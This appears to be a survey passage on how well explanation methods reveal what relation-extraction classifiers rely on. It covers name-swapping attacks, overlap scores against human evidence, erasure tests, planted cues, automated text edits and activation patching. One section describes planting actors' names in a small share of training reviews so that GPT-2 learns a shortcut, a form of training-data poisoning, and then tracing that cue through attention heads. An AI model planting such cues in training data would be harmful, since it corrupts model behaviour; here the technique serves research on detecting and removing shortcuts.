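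The antonym test leaves no gap to fill, but its edits are less reliable because the program changed only the first suitable word, which may not be the decisive one. For example, changing "his first wife" to "his last wife" still describes a marriage, so the classifier would be right to keep its label. Such cases probably account for some of the unchanged predictions, but are unlikely to account for nine in ten.

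Neither test shows that the classifiers ignored the evidence when it was present. If a prediction stays the same after the evidence is masked, something else, such as the names, was enough to support it, but the classifier may also have used the evidence when it was available. Masking does show that, for most predicted relations, the classifiers could make the same prediction without the words that people need to identify the relation.

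### Changing the names in a document

Chen and colleagues also attacked the entity names by masking them, shuffling them among the entities in a document, or replacing them with names absent from the training data.

| Classifier | F1, original | Names masked | Names shuffled | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP (BERT) | 61.1% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 6.1% |
| ATLOP (RoBERTa) | 63.2% | 27.3% | 17.5% | 7.4% |
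| DocuNet | 63.9% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| SSAN | 62.1% | 35.4% | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| EIDER | 64.3% | 35.5% | 23.0% | 8.5% |
| KD | 67.1% | 29.7% | 20.4% | 7.6% |

The objection about unnatural text is strong here, because strange input could itself cause the losses. Shuffling can put a date where a person's name was, so the sentence no longer states the labelled relation. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024) criticise these attacks for that reason in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*. They also note that the unseen names came from a very limited source and could change an entity's type.

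Their own test replaces each name with another of the same detailed type from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, so one boy band becomes another. If the text also uses a short form of the name, the replacement gets a matching short form. On Re-DocRED, a version of DocRED with many missing labels filled in, the F1 of their best classifier fell from 79.3% to 57.0%. Across six classifiers and both corpora, the relative loss was between 21% and 31%. This is far less than the drop from 67.1% to 7.6%, but a careful reader would lose almost nothing, because the documents still state the same relations.

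The errors are mostly failures to recognise relations that the text states, rather than predictions of false ones. Without familiar names, recall for one of the classifiers Meng and colleagues tested fell from 65.5% to 37.3%, while precision fell only from 84.6% to 81.5%. The relative loss was about twice as large when the two arguments never appeared in the same sentence.

The new names were also more obscure. The median number of Wikidata relations per entity fell from 81 to 13, and the share of names that had occurred in the training documents fell from 27% to 7%. The loss therefore reflects the network's reliance on both what it learned about the entities in pretraining and what it learned about their names from the labelled examples, and the experiment can't separate the two.

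*Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals* (Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze, 2024) avoids obscure names by taking replacement entities from the same corpus. The replacements occur in similar contexts and relations to the originals. For example, Eminem's album becomes *London Calling* by Marilyn Manson. After the replacement, a RoBERTa classifier still found 68.6% of the relations it had found in the original documents.

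Some of the missing 31% comes from flaws in the altered documents rather than from the classifier. The researchers read a sample of 50 altered relations and judged only 45 plausible, so even a perfect classifier might not have scored much above 90%. Training on both original and altered documents raised the score to 88.3%, close to that limit, but lowered F1 on the original test from 78.0% to 76.3%. Dependence on names thus seems to explain roughly 20 points of the loss, and training on altered documents can largely remove that dependence.

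### Scoring the overlap with human evidence

Chen and colleagues wanted one number for how closely a classifier's important words match the human evidence. They borrowed mean average precision (MAP) from the evaluation of recommender systems. For each relation, it ranks the words of the document by their attribution scores and computes an average precision (AP) from the top K:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{e_1 p_1 + e_2 p_2 + \cdots + e_K p_K}{K}$$

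Here eᵢ is 1 if the word ranked i-th is human evidence and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the share of the first i words that are human evidence, so evidence near the top of the ranking counts for more. MAP is the mean of these values over all relations.

Chen and colleagues scored five classifiers this way, and all stayed below 10%. They conclude that the classifiers do not understand documents as people do. But the formula makes some low scores unavoidable. A relation with n evidence words can score at most n/K once K exceeds n, even if the ranking is perfect. With just under four evidence words per relation, the best possible average is below 38% at K = 10, below 8% at K = 50 and below 4% at K = 100. The result is much more informative at K = 1, where the top-scoring word was an evidence word for fewer than one relation in ten.

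Argument names also lower the score. In the examples Chen and colleagues print, the human evidence leaves out these names, although any classifier that ties a relation to the right entities has to use them. Suppose an accurate explanation for (Ed, 1561) ranks "Ed" first, "1561" second and "born" third, and "born" is the only word in the human evidence. At K = 3 its score is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%. MAP can therefore be low even when the classifier interprets the sentence correctly.

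### Does a higher overlap mean a more robust classifier?

Chen and colleagues argue that MAP shows which classifiers can be trusted. ATLOP with BERT scores highest, followed by ATLOP with RoBERTa, DocuNet, and then KD and SSAN, which score about the same. They report the same order for how well the classifiers respond to masked evidence and antonyms. EIDER has no MAP score because gradient methods cannot handle the way it combines its inputs.

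The match is only approximate. SSAN responds to antonyms slightly more often than DocuNet, and to masking clearly more often than KD. A bigger problem is that ATLOP with BERT changes its predictions most often under synonyms, which shouldn't affect them, as well as under antonyms, which should, so it may be less stable than the other models.

Subtracting the change under synonyms from the change under antonyms roughly corrects for this. The difference is 7.0 points for SSAN, 5.7 for DocuNet, 5.6 for ATLOP with RoBERTa, 3.3 for KD and 3.1 for ATLOP with BERT. ATLOP with BERT, which has the highest MAP, therefore has the smallest difference. The correction is only rough because the antonym test covered 2,002 relations and the synonym test 5,321, but it removes most of the apparent link.

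Models with higher MAP are not more robust by other measures either. ATLOP with BERT has the lowest F1 under all three name attacks. On 96 documents that other researchers had relabelled from scratch, with a different mix of entities and relations, the five models rank in the reverse of their MAP order, from SSAN with the highest score (48.7%) to ATLOP with BERT with the lowest (40.6%).

Five classifiers are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in much besides their use of evidence. Meng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same BERT classifier with and without renamed copies of the documents. When they included the copies, they penalised the classifier for treating the two versions of a document differently. This made it more robust to new names, and its MAP rose at every K. This supports a connection between MAP and robustness to names, although a classifier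 that relies less on names will tend to rank all other words higher, whether or not they are evidence.

### Is the classifier or the explanation at fault?

Low overlap with human evidence can mean that the classifier uses the wrong words or that the attribution method misidentifies the words the classifier uses. MAP cannot distinguish between these two causes.

The minimal-input test counts against the attributions. If the top-scoring words had produced the label, adding them to the bare names should have helped the classifier recover it, but its performance fell. The test isn't decisive, because the fragments were odd and the words had moved to new positions. Still, it doesn't support the ranking that MAP depends on.

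The all-zero baseline that Chen and colleagues used is also a specific reason to doubt the scores. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the results of integrated gradients and suspected that this baseline was the cause. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models which predict text word by word never learned to read a zero embedding as missing information. Its own model learned to fill in masked words, so it uses the embedding of the mask token as the baseline. BERT and RoBERTa had similar training, so Chen and colleagues could have done the same. Integrated gradients also has settings other than the baseline. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists eight configurations for text, and the ranking of the classifiers by MAP might change with the configuration.

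The full stops may carry information about the whole sentence rather than act as spurious cues. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) kept only the vectors for full stops and question marks in the later layers of GPT-2 and set the rest to zero. The model still answered questions well, which suggests that those vectors held the content of the sentence. The effect was weaker in two other models. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) also found that deleting punctuation and function words from the input consistently made language models perform worse.

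If document classifiers also store information at full stops, a high score for a full stop can be faithful to the model without revealing a spurious cue. But this would not explain why the evidence words score so low, because the words that supplied the stored information should get credit too.

The evidence and name tests do not depend on any of this, because people chose which words were evidence and the researchers changed the text directly. These tests confirm the integrated gradients finding about names. No similar test has confirmed the claims about punctuation and position. Researchers could run one by deleting full stops, or by moving a passage within the document, and checking whether the predictions change.

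### How the two studies fit together

Klöser and colleagues ran less risk of misreporting because their expansion method tests the classifier directly. When RoBERTa gives its final label from the bare arguments, that finding doesn't depend on an attribution score, though it leaves open what RoBERTa does with the rest of the sentence. The 53% F1 that Chen and colleagues obtained from names alone is the same kind of evidence. The two results agree even though Klöser and colleagues studied common nouns and names in news and conversation, while Chen and colleagues studied mostly names in Wikipedia.

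The results differ on how much context matters. RoBERTa changed its prediction for 41% or 84% of the sentences ChatGPT rewrote, while the document classifiers changed at most a tenth of their predictions when a word was replaced with its antonym. The edits differ too much for a direct comparison. ChatGPT replaced everything around the arguments with text that stated a different relation. The antonym test changed only one word, and the rest of the document still suggested the original relation. Wikipedia documents also concern entities that the network may have learned about in pretraining.

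As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated either study on newer classifiers, but related work suggests that the problems persist. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo three worked examples and found that its F1 score fell from 32.4% to 23.1% on documents with replaced names, although that model is now two generations old. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (2025) introduced another sentence-level benchmark with replaced names because existing corpora still let classifiers predict relations from names.

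*Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) reports errors that resemble the event heuristic. In one sentence, a resident of Bridgehampton dies in San Francisco, and a language model labels the pair (Bridgehampton, San Francisco) as "place of death". Neither argument is a person, so the model seems to have given the mention of a death more weight than the argument types. Models trained on each of the study's three corpora made this kind of error. Some also missed plain statements such as "My name is Ruben and I am from Holland", which overreliance on event words would not explain.

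Odd highlights still appear in recent work. *DocXEval* (2026), which compared explanation methods for models that process scanned documents, found that function words dominated the attributions on every task and dataset, and that there was only limited agreement between the methods.

In *XCrowd*, Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux point out that explanations describe what a relation classifier has learned but not what it has failed to learn. Better attributions would not close this gap, so they use crowd workers to identify what is missing. The document classifiers' top-scoring words, for example, include names and full stops, but only the human annotations in DocRED-HWE reveal that "starting at" should have been among them.

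## How an explanation can be checked against the model's decision process

An explanation cannot be compared directly with a classifier's reasons for a prediction. Anyone with access to the network can read every number it computed for "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", but none of those numbers is labelled as the reason for predicting "date of birth". Researchers instead work out how the classifier should behave under some change if the explanation is right, then make the change and see whether the classifier behaves that way. Each check depends on an assumption about the change and misleads when that assumption is false.

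### Erasing words

Erasure tests delete either the marked words or everything else. They turn sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with the model as the decider, into differences between probabilities:

$$\text{suff} = f(x) - f(m) \qquad\qquad \text{comp} = f(x) - f(x \setminus m)$$

Here f(x) is the probability of the label given the full text, m is the marked words, and x ∖ m is the text without them. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness value. Its sufficiency value is near zero, because the marked words alone support the label about as well as the full text does.

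If the explanation marks the relation's arguments, "Ed" and "1561", deleting them leaves no pair to classify, so nearly any explanation that includes the arguments will look comprehensive. One way to avoid this is to keep the arguments in both versions and erase only context words. The table applies this method, with invented numbers, to an explanation that marks "born".

| Classifier | Full sentence | Arguments and "born" | All but "born" | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
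|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs "born" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the argument types | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The explanation looks sufficient for both classifiers, and only comprehensiveness shows that the second one did not need "born". But as with occlusion, a low comprehensiveness score can also mean that a second cue would have been enough. No erasure score computed on Ed's example alone can reveal the event+type heuristic.

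Like occlusion, erasure gives the classifier text unlike its training data, such as "Ed born 1561". In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) got similar scores from deleting words and masking them, so the choice matters little, but both leave fragments. They also mention training new models on data without the words in question, as Hooker and others did in 2019. A new model is used to such inputs, but it may have learned different cues from the original model.

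The problem is worse for explanation methods that search for a good score. Brinner and Zarrieß warn that optimising an input quickly moves it outside the training domain, where networks can give highly confident predictions for what looks like noise. To limit this, their method, MaRC, adds random noise during the search and favours smooth masks. Because MaRC optimises sufficiency and comprehensiveness directly, high scores on those measures are weaker evidence for its explanations than for those of a method that doesn't use them.

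Kamp and colleagues examined what sufficiency values mean in practice, using words that people had marked as evidence in six datasets, including film reviews and hate speech. They fine-tuned four models of similar size on each task. BERT's average values were generally positive. ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, had negative values overall, meaning that it was more confident about the correct label when given only the marked words than when given the full text. The same words in the same texts can score well or badly depending on the model, perhaps because missing context affects models differently.

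Models generally did better on the tenth of examples with the highest sufficiency values than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 62 percentage points in one BERT model that Kamp and colleagues had trained to attend to the marked words. They had expected the opposite pattern, with values near zero going with correct predictions, since the marked words would then be very informative. They conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the unmarked context and propose renaming it "contextual impact".

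Part of that pattern follows from the arithmetic. They used the probability of the correct label, which is below 0.5 when a model chooses wrongly between two labels. The difference then cannot exceed 0.5, whereas for a correct prediction it can approach 1, so the value partly measures whether the model was right. Sufficiency is safer for comparing two explanations of the same prediction by the same model, because f(x) is then the same for both. Even then, it may favour the explanation whose fragment looks more like ordinary text.

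### Planting a cue

A researcher who controls the training data can make certain words decisive and then check whether an explanation identifies them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* set out a protocol for doing this with text classifiers in 2021. The researchers copied some examples from a dataset, inserted invented tokens that occur nowhere else into the copies, and labeled the copies by those tokens alone. This made the dataset 20% larger. They trained one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.

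Before the test can begin, the classifier trained on the enlarged dataset must be almost always right on new examples whose labels depend only on the inserted tokens, and the one trained on the original dataset must do no better than chance. The BERT classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets averaged 99.9% on these examples, and those trained on the originals got 50%. We then know that the inserted tokens decided the first classifier's labels, so a model-faithful explanation should rank them first.

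The researchers used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The score is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. The table gives the lowest and highest scores over nine combinations of rule and dataset, for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

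| Explanation method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of mask or unknown-word tokens | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The integrated gradients here use the classifier's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities. Calculating them with 1,000 points instead of 100 made little difference. The size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in a word's embedding, works best for BERT and is unreliable for the LSTM. It doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the label.

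The second row gives another reason to doubt the low overlap scores that Chen and colleagues obtained with an all-zero baseline. With BERT, that combination often failed to rank even a planted, decisive token at the top, although Chen and colleagues used a different task and different classifiers.

A perfect score on the ordering rule shows only that the explanation ranked both tokens at the top. It can do this equally well for either order, so a reader would see the same two highlights whichever label the classifier chose. The highlights would not show that order mattered. The Ed and John example has the same problem, and the researchers say that such scores reveal neither the interactions between words nor the model's logic.

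Real cues are also weaker than planted tokens. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews, a cue closer to entity bias. In 0.3% of the training set, they put one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Putting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training set, the model misclassified every test review with the misleading name. A name that appeared in 0.1% of the training set and matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

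So a handful of training examples can make a name influential. But a name that reverses a third of the predictions is not the decisive word in every review, so we no longer know the correct ranking of words in any particular review. The protocol provides a known correct ranking only when the cue is strong enough to override everything else, and those cases are also the easiest for explanation methods.

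### When nobody knows the cue

A developer with a new classifier doesn't know which cue to look for in the explanation, unlike someone who planted one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding the cue to images of other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to the class it was planted in, and as normal if no cue did this for more than 10%.

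They then compared the networks' heatmaps with a map marking only the tag, using a similarity measure that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from a network that relied on it scored 0.65 to 0.81. Heatmaps from a normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

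On hand X-rays without the tag, the two networks' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The lower figures count as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so those heatmaps differed. But someone looking at only one heatmap would have no reason to suspect a tag that isn't in the picture. For the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

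Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who received no warning about spurious cues, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Only one group of warned people rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Their explanations measured how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined in advance. Warned people who saw heatmaps still gave a median rating of 3.

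Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain the relevant information even if people cannot see it. For each planted cue, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They also trained a separate program to tell from a single explanation which group of classifiers had produced it. On pictures of simple shapes, the program was right for 80% of heatmaps when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise. Guessing would be right for 50%. Even on pictures without the cue, the program was right for 84% to 90% of heatmaps, provided the pictures came from the class that the cue predicted.

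This shows that the heatmaps differ systematically, but it doesn't solve the developer's problem. The program learned from 70 networks of each kind, all with the same cue, so it had examples of what reliance on that cue looks like. A developer who has one relation classifier and doesn't know what is wrong with it cannot assemble such a collection.

Pooling explanations over many examples is more practical. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the parts of sound clips that most influenced a classifier and had six audio-language models describe them. They kept the concepts that recurred within a class and that at least three of the models produced. Four of their classifiers had learned a spurious cue, because they did significantly worse without it. Three of these cues were clearly identifiable in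 the resulting concepts, such as laughter for a classifier of applause. For the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, the method produced only "continuous sound". It also produced "explosion" for a classifier trained on clean recordings of applause, so a person still has to review the results.

Readers can recognise a highlighted word more easily than a patch of an X-ray. A single highlighted "Washington" looks reasonable in a sentence about where someone lives, but if the name appeared near the top of hundreds of explanations for the same label, a developer would have reason to investigate. Pooling explanations helps much less with the event+type heuristic. "Born" should be near the top for "date of birth", and no word corresponds to the missing check on who was born, so the omission is hard to see in the highlighted words.

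The SpanBERT classifier that Rosenman and colleagues retrained would make a good test case, because the versions before and after retraining differ greatly in how much they rely on the heuristic. If inspectors who saw only the explanations could not tell the two versions apart, the explanations would be hiding this fault.

### Editing the text and measuring the shift

Edits that leave a complete, natural sentence avoid the fragments that erasure creates. *UNMASK* automates the search for cues and the edits that test them. Its main application is natural language inference, in which a classifier predicts whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

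To start the search, GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them, such as "more than half of the words in the shorter sentence also occur in the other". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. A second language model checks whether the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that does not. For language inference, this produced 625 candidate patterns, of which 172 remained after the checks and the removal of near-duplicates.

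The program next runs every pattern on 5,000 training examples and looks for patterns that are associated with a particular label. It measures this association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test that corrects for the number of patterns tried. It must then pass again on held-out examples. The researchers kept the ten best patterns. Negation words in the hypothesis, for instance, had an odds ratio of 2.86 for "contradiction".

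To test whether a trained classifier might use a pattern found in the data, the program selects examples that contain the pattern but for which the associated label is wrong. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often for these examples than for examples without the pattern. It did for all ten patterns, but something else in the selected examples could have caused the errors.

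GPT-4o therefore edits individual examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model judges whether the label still holds. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on what went wrong. For the n accepted pairs, the program calculates the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label y:

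$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[\,p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_j)\,\bigr]$$

A pattern counts as used if the edits lower the probability by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, with the same results in three training runs. Edits that reduced word overlap had the largest effects, lowering the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 points.

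The pattern that failed for both classifiers was "always" or a similar word in the premise together with "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. It had the highest odds ratio, 10.0. *UNMASK* takes its failure as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. That is true in general, but this case is weak support for it, because only 27 pairs were available and the average probability still fell by 7.4 points. The researchers calculate that a test this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed.

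The result also depends on the edits keeping the label. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 accepted edits did so, but only 45 of the 50 for language inference. The failures were small shifts in meaning, such as "never" becoming "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into an unrelated pair. If one edit in ten did this and lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 50 points, the average would fall by 5 points even if the classifier responded correctly to the change in meaning. The measured falls for the negation patterns were 7 to 10 points, so such errors could account for a good part of them. They are less likely to explain the effects of word overlap, which are larger.

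On sentiment, the search found patterns such as "stupid", "crap" or "terrible" in negative film reviews. None of the 13 patterns that the researchers could test had a significant effect on BERT. This shows that BERT did not depend on those exact words to recognise a negative review. It doesn't show that BERT ignores them, because an edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative will usually leave or add other negative words, so the prediction should stay the same.

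The same feature makes the method unsuitable, as it stands, for the event+type heuristic. The heuristic is easy to code as "the sentence mentions a birth and the arguments are a person and a year", but nobody can remove the birth from Ed's sentence and keep the label "date of birth", because the birth is the evidence for that label. Testing relation classifiers also requires edits that change the correct label, to see whether the prediction changes to match.

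### A set of edits for relation classifiers

No published run of *UNMASK* covers relation extraction, but edits to the sentence about Ed can separate the cues that matter for this task. The subject is the person named in the column heading, except in the second row, where new names replace Ed and John.

| Edit | Sentence | Ed and 1561 | John and 1561 | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
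| None | Ed was born in 1561, the son of John | date of birth | no relation | |
| New names | Hugh was born in 1561, the son of Martin | date of birth | no relation | The names affect the label |
| Names exchanged | John was born in 1561, the son of Ed | no relation | date of birth | The classifier doesn't check who was born |
| Nearest person changed | Ed, the son of John, was born in 1561 | date of birth | no relation | It picks the person closest to "born" |
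| First person changed | John's son Ed was born in 1561 | date of birth | no relation | It picks the first person in the sentence |
| Event replaced | Ed was knighted in 1561, the son of John | no relation | no relation | The arguments alone are enough |

A classifier that follows the event+type heuristic predicts "date of birth" for both people in every row except the last. One that uses only the types predicts it in the last row too. Exchanging the names is the most informative edit because it keeps the same words and changes only who was born. A classifier could still pass this test by choosing the person who comes first or the one closest to the verb, but the next two rows rule out those possibilities.

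In the last row, the label could remain because of either the names or the types. Replacing the names as well would show which. Combining edits also shows how a classifier uses two cues, such as familiar names and the verb "works for". If either cue is enough for the label, the label disappears only when both change. If the classifier needs both, changing either one removes the label. If it uses only the names, changing the verb has no effect.

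As in *UNMASK*, it is better to record probabilities than just labels, since a cue can have an influence without changing the outcome. For the exchange of names, one would calculate

$$\Delta_{\text{link}} = p(\text{birth} \mid \text{Ed born}) - p(\text{birth} \mid \text{John born})$$

where both terms are the classifier's probability of "date of birth" for Ed and 1561. The difference is close to 1 if the classifier checks who was born and close to 0 if it only notices a birth. A single sentence proves little, so one would average over many, with several replacement names and verbs for each, and have people confirm the correct labels. Rosenman and colleagues' challenge set would be a good source, because many of its sentences already contain a true and a false pair.

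These edits test the classifier. To test an explanation, one has to derive a prediction from it before making the edit. If the explanation attributes the label almost entirely to "Ed" and "1561", then replacing "born" with "knighted" should hardly change the label's probability. If it attributes the label mostly to "born", the probability should fall. An explanation can pass all such tests and still not be testable on the most important edit, exchanging the names, because a list of word scores implies no prediction when the words are the same before and after.

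### Changing the network's internal activations

Edits show that something in the text affects the prediction, but not how the effect travels through the network. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect of their actors' names through GPT-2. They ran the model on a positive review that mentioned the "negative" actor, and again with a neutral name of the same length and gender. In a third run, they used the first text but replaced one component's output with its output from the second run. If this changed the balance between the two labels, the component carried some of the name's effect. The technique is called path patching because the researcher can also choose which later components receive the replacement.

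The largest effect came from an attention head in the last layer, with smaller effects from two heads in the layer before. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.) The main head gave more weight to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed more strongly towards one label. Most of the information these heads picked up came from the network's first feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that this early layer retrieves what the network has learned about the name, and that the heads then use it to push the output towards a label before the network has taken the whole review into account.

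They tested this account by transferring only the activity along this path. GPT-2 classified 83.1% of positive reviews correctly with a neutral name and 63.5% with the name of the "negative" actor. When the text contained the neutral name but the path carried the activity from the actor's name, accuracy was 72.1%. The path therefore accounts for about 56% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative reviews, where the same name raises accuracy.

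Unlike edits, this distinguishes a name that affects the prediction on its own from one whose effect depends on the context, and it identifies parts of the network to change. Eshuijs and colleagues report that switching off the attention heads involved greatly reduced the effect of the names and did little harm to the rest of the classification.

It also has familiar weaknesses. The third run mixes activations in a way that never occurs when the network reads an ordinary text, so it has the same problem as unnatural inputs. The researchers knew the cue in advance because they had planted it, and they needed a matching neutral name for every comparison. GPT-2 is also a small model from 2019.

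For relation extraction, swapping Ed and John gives a suitable pair of sentences, since both have the same words and normally the same number of tokens. If Ed is marked as the subject in both, a classifier that checks who was born gives them different labels. One could transfer activations between the two runs to find the components responsible for the difference. If those components also mattered when the names appeared in a different order, as in "John's son Ed was born in 1561", they would probably be tracking who was born rather than a position in the sentence.

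### When several checks agree

Agreement between checks is stronger evidence when they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Occlusion, Shapley values and erasure scores all come from running the classifier on text with words missing. If they agree that "born" matters, their agreement may only reflect how the classifier reacts to incomplete text. Replacing "born" with "knighted" has different weaknesses, and patching has others.

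Suppose a classifier labels the relation between John and 1561 as "date of birth", and the explanation gives "born" a high score. The label disappears when "knighted" replaces "born", but remains when Ed and John swap places. Copying the classifier's activations at "born" into the "knighted" sentence restores the label. Together, these results would be strong evidence that the classifier used the mention of a birth in this case without checking whose it was.

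Even if the checks agreed, they would cover only one sentence and its variants. The same classifier may connect events with people correctly in simpler sentences, as the classifiers in Rosenman and colleagues' tests did much of the time, and only a large sample could show how often it does. The agreement also wouldn't show that "born" was the only cue. Each check compares the original sentence with an alternative that somebody chose, so the checks would miss any cue that is the same in every version, such as the style of an old biographical dictionary.

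## Systems trained to explain their own extractions

The methods described so far explain an already trained classifier from outside. Some researchers instead train a system to produce an explanation together with each label. Depending on what the training rewards, the explanation can come to match the evidence people would mark, contain whatever helps to produce the correct label, or describe the system's own computation. Only the last would make it model-faithful, and it is the hardest to train for, because nobody has examples of correct descriptions of that computation.

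### Choosing the sentences that matter

In *Relation Extraction with Explanation*, Shahbazi, Fern and colleagues (2020) used distant supervision, a way of getting training data without annotators. A program collects all the sentences that mention two entities into a "bag" and labels the bag with the relations that a knowledge base lists for them. Some of these sentences state the relation, while others only mention both entities. Classifiers for such data usually learn a weight for each sentence, and these weights can also serve as an explanation.

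To test these explanations, the researchers marked whether each of the 6,444 sentences in test bags with a relation states that relation. They then used Kendall's correlation to measure how often an explanation ranks a sentence that states the relation above one that doesn't. The correlation is 1 if this always happens and −1 if it never does.

They also changed the training in two ways. They replaced the names of the arguments with detailed entity types, so that the model had to read the rest of the sentence. And they added a distractor to each bag that has a relation: a sentence about two other entities of the same types that do not stand in this relation, with the bag's own arguments put in their place. An extra term in the training loss teaches the model to ignore it:

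$$\max\bigl(0,\ \gamma + g_d - \max_s g_s\bigr) + |g_d|$$

g_s is the contribution of an original sentence s to the relation's score, estimated by multiplying the sentence's vector by its gradient. g_d is the distractor's contribution, estimated the same way. The first part of the loss penalises the model unless some original sentence contributes more than the distractor by a margin γ. The second part pushes the distractor's contribution towards zero. Nobody has to mark the right sentence, because the loss uses contributions estimated from the model's own computation.

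The table gives the correlations for one of their two models when it was confident of the correct relation.

| Input | Removing the sentence | Size of the gradient | Gradient times input | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Types | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Names and types | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Types, with distractors | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

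Replacing the names improved every measure. With both names and types, the model was slightly more accurate than with types alone, but all four correlations were lower, presumably because the names let it predict the label without using the rest of the sentence.

The effect of the distractors is less clear. The score for gradient times input rose from 0.40 to 0.49, but the loss trains this quantity. The score for the learned weights also improved, though in the other model it fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70. Scores on the most direct of the four tests, which removes a sentence and measures the effect, hardly changed in either model. The distractors may therefore have improved the scores more than they changed which sentences the model depends on.

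Shahbazi and colleagues got their most accurate results by also giving the model vectors that represent the two entities, learned partly from Wikipedia facts. With types and distractors, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 27.8 to 34.1. These vectors do not pass through the sentences, so sentence scores cannot show their influence. They also reintroduce information about which entities are involved, which can bring back entity bias.

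### Writing a rule for each prediction

Tang and Surdeanu (2021), in *Interpretability Rules*, started from 4,697 hand-written relation extraction patterns, such as a subject followed by "was born on" and an object. They trained a classifier together with a decoder, a network that writes a pattern meant to explain each prediction. The classifier scored 67.0% F1 on TACRED, compared with 66.4% for a similar one trained without patterns.

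The decoder's patterns were close to the human ones, scoring 92.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. The score covers only sentences that a human pattern matches. Tang and Surdeanu read 176 of the decoder's rules and judged that 33.5% explained the prediction correctly, 31.3% did so approximately and 26.1% did not. They skipped the rest, where the classifier had missed the relation. An approximate rule might contain "president" where the human pattern had "CEO".

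Such a rule captures the right idea, but it cannot have produced the label because it doesn't match the sentence. Even a perfect rule would not have produced the label. The decoder learns to imitate human rules, and the classifier never uses the decoder's output, so deleting the decoder after training would not change any labels.

### Tagging words and then classifying

Their next system gives the explanation a part in the decision. In *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire* (2023), Tang and Surdeanu train a tagger that marks the important words in a sentence, and a relation classifier that uses only the vectors of the marked words and the two arguments:

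$$h = \bar h_{\text{tagged}} \circ \bar h_{\text{subject}} \circ \bar h_{\text{object}}$$

Each bar denotes the average of those tokens' vectors, and ∘ concatenates the three averages. SpanBERT computes the vectors after type placeholders replace the arguments. A separate classifier first predicts whether the sentence states any relation.

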